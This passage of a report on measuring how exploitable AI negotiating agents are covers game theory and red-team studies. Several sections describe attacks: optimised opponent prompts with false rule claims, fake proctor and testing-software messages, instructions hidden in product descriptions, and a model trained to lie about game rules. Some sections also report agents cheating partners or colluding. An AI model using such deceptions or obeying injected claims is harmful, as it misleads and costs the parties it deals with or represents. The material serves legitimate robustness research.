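- **Shortfall from the security level:** $\max_{\pi_1'} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$.
- **Opponent's gain over a reference agreement:** $u_2(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) - u_2^{\text{ref}}$.

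| Measure | Question | Reference point | Easy responder | Firm responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, at an offer of $3 | Could the agent have done better against this opponent? | The opponent's actual strategy | $0 | $3 |
| Payoff against a self-interested best responder | What does the agent earn once a profit-seeker knows its strategy? | The opponent's payoffs | $1 | $4 |
| Shortfall from the security level | How far below its best guarantee can a hostile opponent push it? | The security level, here $0 | $0 | $0 |
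| Opponent's gain | How much more does the opponent get than under a reasonable deal? | An agreed standard, here $5 each | $4 | $1 |

An agent's regret depends on which opponent it faces. Besides the sum and the average described earlier, researchers use the largest single regret, as in the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium. If three players have regrets of 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 6, the average is 2 and the largest is 3.

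Measuring an agent's payoff against a best responder requires a rule for choosing between tied best responses. In the concert game, both of Column's moves are best responses to Row's equilibrium mix, but Row earns 8/3 if Column chooses Bach and 2/3 if it chooses Stravinsky. A cautious evaluator would report the lower figure, or both.

If either side can walk away from a negotiation, the agent's security level is what it gets without a deal. Most sensible agents have no shortfall from this level, so the measure rarely distinguishes between them. It does detect an agent that accepts a deal worse than no deal. For example, a buyer who values an item at $100 but can be talked into paying $150 has a shortfall of $50.

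The reference agreement in the table is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the payoffs if no deal is reached. When both are zero, the solution splits the ten dollars equally. If the responder could earn two dollars elsewhere, its share would rise to six.

Other standards give different answers. Stastny and colleagues show that in the concert game, maximising the total payoff selects Bach, while maximising the lower of the two payoffs selects Stravinsky. The Nash bargaining solution selects a coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky. If Column always goes along with Bach, Row earns 4. That equals Row's payoff under the first standard, and is 2 more than under the second and 1 more than under the third. Whether Column is being exploited therefore depends on a judgement about fairness.

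Insisting on one standard can protect an agent, but two agents that insist on different standards get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found that cooperation fell sharply when they paired agents trained on different standards. Agents that could switch standards cooperated more, but an agent willing to accept either standard followed whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on. They conclude that resisting exploitation trades off against cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

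### Why both sides' payoffs matter

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) had people bargain over books, hats and basketballs with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each side had private values for the items, which totalled 10 points for the whole pool, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. The people earned money for their points. The table shows three of the five agents, with averages from human pairs for comparison.

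| Person's opponent | Person's points | Opponent's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |
| Agent chosen for fairness | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |
| Agent trained by self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| Agent chosen for competitiveness | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |

The competitive agent held people to the lowest score but also earned the least. It would look like the hardest agent to exploit if judged only by its opponents' gains. The self-play agent earned the most, though its lead over the fair agent is within the margin of error. None of these figures is a worst case, because each person played each agent only once and had no chance to study it.

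### Cooperation as a best response

In repeated games, an agent can benefit from resisting exploitation without becoming hostile. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does.

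*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that mutual defection is also the only equilibrium over a known number of rounds, but that cooperation becomes possible when the players don't know how long the game will last. For example, if each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, a match averages ten rounds.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An opponent who always cooperates with tit-for-tat averages 30 points a match, while one who always defects gets 5 in the first round and about 9 in the rest of the match. Alternating between cooperation and defection earns about 26, so full cooperation is a best response.

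| Agent | Its payoff against a self-interested best responder | The responder's payoff | Its payoff against a hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The security level is 10, which an agent can guarantee by always defecting. Tit-for-tat falls only one point short of that, because it cooperates once with an opponent that always defects. Against an opponent who only wants points, it earns three times as much as always defecting would.

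If both sides know that there will be exactly ten rounds, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, even though equilibrium theory predicts defection in every round. With this reply, the opponent gets 32 and tit-for-tat gets 27.

Contracts create the same temptation. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, simulate a customer and a supplier who negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then carry it out over 11 weeks. Equilibria offer little guidance there, since in some of them nobody trades and messages mean nothing. The test instead uses three reference players:

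- **Complier:** earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract.
- **Exploiter:** plays a best response to a complier, which usually means not performing its side at all.
- **Conditional complier:** keeps to the contract until it sees the other side break it, then plays a best response to an exploiter.

These opponents help distinguish an agent that fails to defend itself from one that cheats a willing partner. If agents were scored on profit alone, cheating would raise their scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol often earned extra as a customer by withholding the final payment after the supplier had delivered everything.

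The assumption that opponents are self-interested can also fail. Extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, discovered by William Press and Freeman Dyson, take an outsized share of the gains from cooperation but still make full cooperation the partner's most profitable reply. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), these strategies outscored every human they faced but earned less than generous strategies. People refused to cooperate fully, even though this lowered their own earnings. A test against purely self-interested opponents would therefore overestimate what a greedy agent can earn from people.

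### Three or more players

With three players, an equilibrium strategy can earn less than its equilibrium payoff even when the others also play equilibrium strategies. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player chooses a point from a different even spacing, two of them can end up close together.

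Poker has the same problem. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes infinitely many equilibria for a four-card version of the game. Player 1 plays the same way in all of them, while player 2 has some choice about how often to bluff with its two weakest cards. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
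|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, player 2 never bluffs | −0.021 | −0.021 | +0.042 |
| Equilibrium, player 2 bluffs as much as it can | −0.031 | −0.021 | +0.052 |
| Players 2 and 3 use different equilibria | −0.021 | −0.031 | +0.052 |

No player has any regret in the first two rows. Player 2 can still increase player 1's losses by half and pass the money to player 3 without reducing its own payoff. In the last row, player 2 does worse than in any equilibrium of the family, even though every player's strategy comes from an equilibrium in that family.

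An agent's designer therefore has to choose an equilibrium without knowing which ones the other players will choose. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) used a strategy from this family with the best worst-case payoff, but that worst case assumes the other players also use strategies from the family. Computing even one equilibrium is hard enough that *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still uses this four-card game as a test.

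### Two against one

Regret and NashConv measure gains from one player changing its strategy at a time, so they miss what players could gain by working together. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) shows that two allied players in a simpler version of three-player Kuhn poker can transfer profit to each other over repeated hands.

Allies can coordinate without communicating during play. Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination in team games*, study partners who agree on tactics beforehand and then see only each other's public actions. In one example, which amounts to hide-and-seek, an opponent hides on the left or the right, and two partners win 2 points if both go to the correct side. If each independently picks a side at random, they both find the opponent a quarter of the time and average 0.5 points. If they toss one coin beforehand and both follow it, they average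 1. The opponent can't reduce that average even if it knows their method, as long as it doesn't see the result of the toss. In poker, partners could also agree beforehand that a certain bet signals a certain card.

An evaluator can treat the coalition as a single opponent that wants to minimise the agent's payoff. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum again, so the original definition of exploitability applies. But Farina and colleagues note that finding the best coordinated plan is computationally hard, and colluders who share profits may not be trying to minimise the agent's payoff.

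*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measures a coalition's profit instead. In its seven-player version of the board game Diplomacy, a player earns points each year for holding more territory than it has military units, so everyone can gain by disarming. The paper proves that disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players, because the other players will seize an attacker's territory. Disarming two years before the end is an exception, because the others would have too little time to retaliate.

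For a coalition $C$, their score is the gain of its least successful member:

$$\min_{i \in C}\big[u_i(\text{exploiters in } C, \text{ agents elsewhere}) - u_i(\text{agents everywhere})\big].$$

The reported score is the highest among the several coalitions tried. A single exploiter could profit against the language models of the time. Adding a second lowered the score even though the two captured more territory, because they had to share it. A lower score can therefore accompany more damage to the other players.

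### Why Pluribus was judged by its winnings

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Its strategy came from a form of CFR, which is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm argued that no game-theoretic standard was convincing for such games, and aimed instead to beat top human players consistently.

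In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) after the correction for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus beat them by an average of 3.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5.

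The second test comes closer to measuring exploitability. Six copies of Pluribus would break even on average across the seats, so any profit a lone human made would be a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating from Pluribus's strategy. Both humans lost, so the bound is uninformative, as with any failed attack.

Brown and Sandholm suggest that Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days mean the professionals could not find weaknesses to exploit. But the difference between Pluribus's results in the first 5,000 hands and the last 5,000 has a margin of error of about 10 bb/100, so in a match this short, luck could have hidden a substantial improvement by the professionals.

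Neither test included deliberate collusion. The professionals in the main test earned money for their individual results, and the copies of Pluribus did not know who they were playing and could not adapt to them. The experiments are good evidence of skill against strong players acting for themselves, but they do not limit how much a prepared coalition could win.

### When the moves are sentences

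A poker player has a short list of legal moves, while a negotiator can write anything. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense, and a conversation can last many turns. Nobody can search all of these for a best response, so an attacker's results give at best a lower bound on exploitability, even if the prices and goods are simple.

To measure outcomes, researchers separate the deal from the conversation. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents talk freely but also have structured actions that software can score. Sajja and Zimmermann let agents write the whole contract in free text. Another language model then translates it into prices, delivery and payment schedules, and up to four kinds of contingency clause. A manual check found no translation errors in the final agreements, but those agents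 were not trying to fool the translator. An attacker might look for wording that the translator and the other party would interpret differently.

Payoffs may also be private. An evaluator can assign each side's values in a simulation, but in a real negotiation the other side has reason to hide them. Without those values, the evaluator can't calculate the opponent's best response or how much the opponent would gain from it over a reference agreement. Hidden values can also make the reference agreement unrealistic. Sajja and Zimmermann compute the best contracts that fully honest parties could reach, but note that self-interested parties with secrets generally fall short of them. They therefore also compare agents with a simple negotiator that keeps its information private and lowers its demands as the deadline approaches.

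Persuasion, false claims and injected instructions (text that tricks a model into obeying the other side) affect measured exploitability only if the evaluator includes them in the game. An attacker that can send only prices can't use them, just as local best response could not exploit Full Cards until it could make unfamiliar bets. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), which trains language models to avoid exploitation and collusion, uses only two-player games with fixed lists of actions. It describes free-form negotiation and games with more players as harder cases.

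Suppose an agent is buying an item for an owner who values it at $100, and the seller's cost is $60. The Nash bargaining price is $80. If the seller invents a rival bid of $95 and the agent pays $96, the seller gains $16 more than at the Nash price. The agent is still $4 better off than without a deal, so its security-level shortfall is zero. If an instruction hidden in the product description persuades the agent to pay $150, the shortfall is $50. A test that allowed only numerical offers could miss both weaknesses.

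The payoffs also have to cover harm outside the deal. An agent that reveals its owner's price limit or sends a confidential file may still get a good price in that deal. Unless the evaluator sets a payoff penalty for such leaks, the measured exploitability will leave out the harm they do.

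## Tests of language-model negotiators against hostile and trained opponents

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Researchers have tested language-model negotiators against opponents ranging from ordinary models to programs trained to beat them. Most of these opponents were not good at causing losses, so a small loss to them doesn't show that a negotiator is hard to exploit.

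### Comparing choices with an equilibrium

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compared language models' results with the equilibria of auctions, markets and public goods games, and matched the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave in to pressure and shifted their decisions towards the first number mentioned, an effect called anchoring.

An agent's distance from equilibrium doesn't show how much an opponent could win. Suppose two bidders each value an item at a private amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. At equilibrium, each bids half its value. Against an equilibrium bidder, an agent that values the item at $50 earns an average of $12.00 if it bids $30, compared with $12.50 if it bids $25. If the agent always bids 60% of its value, even an opponent that responds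 optimally earns a sixth less than at equilibrium, because the agent wins more often. Conceding too much is more dangerous, because the other side gets the money.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, computed equilibria of a game in which each player chooses a language model from a pool to negotiate for it. The equilibria cover only the models in that pool, so an outside opponent could beat any of those models.

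### Ordinary models as opponents

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The ten terms included the price, delivery date, model and warranty, and random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. For each side, a score of 0 means the deal is no better than walking away, and a score of 1 means it is ideal. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. Each condition had 100 trials.

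| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the buyer's list didn't help the seller. The buyer's score rose by more than chance would explain, while the drop in the seller's score could be due to chance. These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's average barely changes when the seller has the list (0.566 to 0.561), and the seller's falls from 0.388 to 0.314.

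In their written reasoning, the models usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers then gave buyers what they wanted without asking for much in return. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. Requiring both sides to write down a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

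Neither side had practised against the other, so these results show missed profit but are weak evidence about exploitability. They do suggest that an attacker might start with the opening price. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

That is only a correlation, because the models chose their own opening prices. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the opening price. When the seller of a camera opened at $550 instead of $520, three older Gemini models paid $5 to $15 more on average. Letting the buyer make the first offer lowered the price further for two of the models but raised it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

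Agents can bargain in unusual ways and still do well. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), model buyers opened at the seller's minimum price of $225,000, while people opened near $230,000, and the models' deals were cheaper than the people's. The paper criticises the models' low openings, although a low opening helps a buyer. Several model sellers in the same experiment had a more serious fault, as they often revealed their minimum price early despite instructions to keep it private. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents that made aggressive offers earned more than the 216 human participants and the language models, even though the other players often rejected those offers.

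In a larger market, a seller may be able to exploit AI agents just by answering quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made speed 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality. Any business that knows about this preference can use it. According to Microsoft, which built the simulation, the total benefit to customers using Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600 units as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. That drop measures poor shopping rather than exploitation.

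### Scripted pressure

Some tests give the opponent a fixed tactic. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that agents using 2024 models could significantly raise their payoffs by pretending to be desperate or insulting the other side. In an MIT competition, people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth was important to success, while dominant agents claimed more of the value in the deals they reached. MIT Sloan adds that prompt injection was also highly effective. The competition results are averages across the entries, so they suggest tactics to try but don't show how much a prepared opponent could win from a particular agent.

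Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested buyers against three hostile sellers. They first trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer, using real products from Amazon. If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's share of the available gain is

$$\frac{B-P}{B-C}.$$

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer a 0.75 share of the $20 difference. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, prompted to be neutral, to beg for more money, to threaten and insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. Software prevented it from selling below cost. Each buyer negotiated four times over each of 128 products it had not seen in training. The table shows the buyers' average shares.

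| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.839 | 0.699 | 0.501 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.239 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.370 | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.008 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 0.327 | 0.294 | 0.104 | 0.007 |

The trained buyer did best in every column. Against the begging seller, its share was 67% higher than GPT-5.4's, which is less than the doubling that Liu and colleagues describe. They attribute the larger models' low shares against this seller to "artificial empathy", but begging hardly affected those models. GPT-5.4's share was only 0.02 lower than against the neutral seller, while the trained buyer's was 0.14 lower.

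Both buyers lost about 0.3 against the insulting seller. This seller may have made smaller concessions, and we can't separate the effect of its language from that of its prices in this test. None of the sellers adapted to the buyer, so each column measures the loss to one fixed tactic.

### Thirty thousand unusual tactics

Testers can also generate tactics in bulk. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, May 2026) describes using a language model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating tactics. In one tactic, based on an article about neural networks, a buyer claims that its payment software is mathematically unable to pay more than $3.

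Huang and colleagues gave the generated tactics to a GPT-5 buyer, which had $30 to spend on coffee beans it valued at $8 each. The seller had ten beans, valued them at $4 each, and could always refuse to trade. Without the tactics, GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations with itself. When the buyer used them, GPT-5 sellers accepted less than $4 a bean in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers in 0.2%, and sellers using Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%.

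These rates average over good and bad tactics, whereas an attacker would use the best one. If tactic $s$ causes a loss with probability $q_s$, the test measures the left-hand side of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} q_s \;\le\; \max_s q_s.$$

An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every tactic works once in 200 attempts, or that 150 of the 30,000 tactics work every time and the rest never do. Repeating the successful tactics many times would show which is closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues warn that an agent might lose money on one transaction in 200, but that forecast assumes opponents choose their tactics at random.

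The count also leaves out bad deals above $4. If an opponent's tactic lowers the sale price from $6 to $4.10, the opponent gains $1.90, but the test records no loss.

### Searching for the most profitable prompt

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, searched for a different attack on each model. The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its instructions:

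1. Start with a few prompts for the opponent and write several variations of each.
2. Have the opponent negotiate with the fixed target several times under each variation.
3. Keep the variations that earned the opponent the highest average profit, and repeat from the first step.

The search used only profit as feedback, so it needed no list of known attacks. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning prompt in 20 new negotiations, so that a lucky score during the search could not inflate the result.

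In their bargaining game, two players had up to ten turns to divide 100 points. Each had a private cost of 30 if they reached a deal, which left a joint profit of 40. Without a deal, both earned nothing. The table gives average profits per negotiation. The last column comes from a later test in which the target's prompt contained extra rules.

| Target | Opponent, before search | Opponent, after search | Target, after search | Target, with extra rules |
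|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, none of the six targets appeared exploitable, and the opponent got about half the joint profit. After the search, all six lost money on average, although they could have earned zero by refusing to make a deal. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted 5 of 100 points when the deal cost it 30.

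GPT-5.2 seems to have held the opponent to the lowest profit, but its own losses were much larger than Kimi K2's. Profits add up to 40 when there is a deal and to zero when there isn't. GPT-5.2 and its opponent averaged 26 together, which means that they reached a deal in 13 of the 20 negotiations. In those 13, GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 points. Its refusals in the other seven make the results less certain, and the 95% interval for the opponent's average runs from 25 to 53. (The paper labels its intervals as ranges for the increase in profit, but they match the opponent's average profit after the search.)

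The successful messages were mostly false statements about the rules. In one, the opponent told the target that the target's profit was the total minus the target's share, and that an offer of 25 was therefore worth 75. In an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, the opponent sent a fake proctor's notice saying that any bid above 3 would count as zero. In a sale where the seller's cost was $40, the buyer posed as the testing software and said the safest action was to accept $18.

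Wang and colleagues describe these mainly as negotiating tactics rather than prompt injection, though they label the fake testing software an injection. A real opponent could send the same text in an open chat, which is what matters for the measurement. It is less certain how a deployed agent would react, because a model in an artificial game has some reason to believe a message about a test but might be more suspicious of one during a real sale.

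Results from an opponent that improved against the particular target are much stronger evidence of exploitability than results from a fixed tactic. The target's average loss is still only a lower bound on how far it falls short of its security level, because the search covered only prompts for one model.

### Training an opponent's weights

An attacker can also train the opposing model. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer against a fixed Qwen3-30B seller, although they present it as a better negotiator rather than as an attack. On new products, the buyer got 84% of the available gain, up from 24% before training. The seller therefore gave the trained buyer at least 34 percentage points more than an even split would have. Software blocked sales below cost, so the test could not show whether the buyer could have made the seller sell at a loss.

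During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which caused many negotiations to fail. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again while bargaining for longer. On a beauty product with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and paid the full $56. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought at $30.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained opponents for a game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, never the same as the other. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then state at the same time how many coins they want. If player $a$ claims $p_a$ coins and player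 $b$ claims $p_b$, player $a$ receives

$$\frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a+p_b)}.$$

If the two claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise, the players split the coins in proportion to their claims. After the round, both players see the hands and the claims.

The best joint plan is to tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows what this plan and three alternatives earn per round if each player has the winning hand half the time.

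| Behaviour | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the joint plan | 50 | 50 |
| Player 1 always claims ten, player 2 follows the plan | 52.5 | 25 |
| Player 1 also convinces player 2 that player 1 always has the winning hand | 55 | 0 |
| Both always claim ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A cheater gains far less than its partner loses. An agent that believes every lie loses all 50 points, while its opponent gains only 5. Reporting only the opponent's gain would make the agent look almost unexploitable.

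Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, rewarding it only for its own points. Qwen did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more while GPT-OSS-120B earned less, and the gap then grew. In some rounds Qwen misstated the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, for instance, it said that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. A similar attack on GPT-5 nano began to work after about 150 steps.

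The results are averages of three training runs for GPT-OSS-120B and a single run for GPT-5 nano. Both targets used low reasoning effort, and a model that reasons longer might avoid errors such as missing that rock beats scissors. The experiment is still close to a direct test of exploitability, because the learner practised against one fixed strategy and kept whatever worked. It was also cheap, as each run took about 56 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, plus about $300 in fees for GPT-5 nano.

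### Training negotiators that are harder to exploit

When two models learn Trust-and-Split by playing each other for their own points, both end up claiming everything. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment to avoid this. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if its advantage $A_t^1$ is positive, meaning that player 1 does better after it than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

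$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is the other player's advantage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If player 1 has done well in recent rounds, the sum is positive and training favours moves that also help player 2. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training favours moves that hurt player 2. The agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat.

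Piche and colleagues then trained new opponents against fixed agents of this kind, and the opponents learned to cooperate because cooperation scores higher under the payoffs above. Against tit-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates in all ten rounds scores 500 points, while one that always claims everything scores 300 (52.5 in the first round and 27.5 in each of the other nine). As in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response is to cooperate until the last round and then claim everything, which adds only 2.5 points.

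Greedy agents, trained only for their own points, earned 50.6 points per round against unconditional cooperators, who earned 17.5. Against Advantage Alignment agents, the greedy agents earned 30.0 and their opponents earned 26.2. Two Advantage Alignment agents playing together averaged 41.6 each. The method therefore lost some of the gains from full cooperation but protected agents much better against greedy opponents.

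The method doesn't work reliably yet. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents became greedy themselves, which lowered the average to 41.6. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down. The opponents that failed to exploit these agents all used one learning method, so opponents trained another way might still exploit them. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat did not produce the same behaviour in this game.

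Wang and colleagues tried a much simpler repair. They showed each target its worst negotiations, asked it to write short rules for avoiding the same mistakes, and added the rules to its prompt. All six targets then made a profit against the same opponent, but the profit was at most 9.3 points, and an even split would have given them about 20. This test reused the old attack on the repaired targets, and in Go that kind of test made every repair look almost complete. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most repaired targets also held up against new searches for an attack, but that a minority needed further rounds of repair.

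Training for profit can also remove some basic faults. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that agents sometimes exceeded their budgets in consumer deals. Liu and colleagues' Qwen3-30B buyer did so in 10% of negotiations before training and in 0.1% after training that heavily penalized overspending. This nearly eliminates one way to make the agent lose money. Liu and colleagues did not train a seller against the finished buyer, so it is unknown how much such a seller could win from it.

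### Reusing one exploit across many deployments

Two companies that use the same model may give it different instructions, tools and spending limits. If an exploit works on only a share $r$ of deployments, the attacker's break-even point rises from the earlier $C/g$ uses (the cost of finding the exploit divided by the gain per use) to about

$$\frac{C}{r\,g}$$

attempts. The attack on GPT-5 nano shows how small this number can be. At an assumed $3 an hour for the chip, it cost about $470. If a similar attack gained $5 on half of all deployments, it would pay for itself after 188 negotiations.

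The evidence on $r$ is indirect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the extra rules changed only GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, but its average result against the same opponent went from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 7. An exploit that works on one copy of a model can therefore fail on another copy with a different prompt. But those rules came from records of the same attack, so ordinary differences between companies' prompts may offer much less protection.

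Some weaknesses extend beyond one model. Liu and colleagues' buyer had trained only against a Qwen3 seller, but it also did well against GPT-5.4 as the seller. Its published share was 0.408, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The paper gives the same figures for completed deals and for all negotiations, which can't be right, since a quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations failed. If the figures cover only completed deals, the averages over all negotiations are about 0.31 and 0.17. Either way, the trained buyer no longer got more than an even split, so it had carried over a general skill at haggling rather than an exploit specific to GPT-5.4.

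In Piche and colleagues' experiment, the same false claim about rock-paper-scissors worked on both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, although a separate learner discovered it for each model. Every model tested in Magentic Marketplace preferred first proposals, so a business could exploit this preference without knowing which model a customer uses. Prompt injection there worked on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to it.

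None of these experiments developed an attack on one deployment and then ran it unchanged against others with different prompts, tools and model versions, which would directly test whether the attack transfers. They also used models from 2025 and early 2026. In Foster's matching-pennies experiment, newer models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 played opponents fitted to their choices, but that game involves no conversation.

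Reuse also changes the pattern of losses for a company with many agents. If an agent makes a bad deal at random in 0.5% of negotiations, 10,000 negotiations produce about 50 bad deals, and the company can allow for that in its prices. If the 0.5% instead comes from a tactic that always works but that few opponents know yet, the losses could spread to almost every negotiation once someone publishes the tactic. Agents that talk to one another can also spread an attack. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one malicious message passed through more than 100 connected agents and kept circulating for over 12 minutes.
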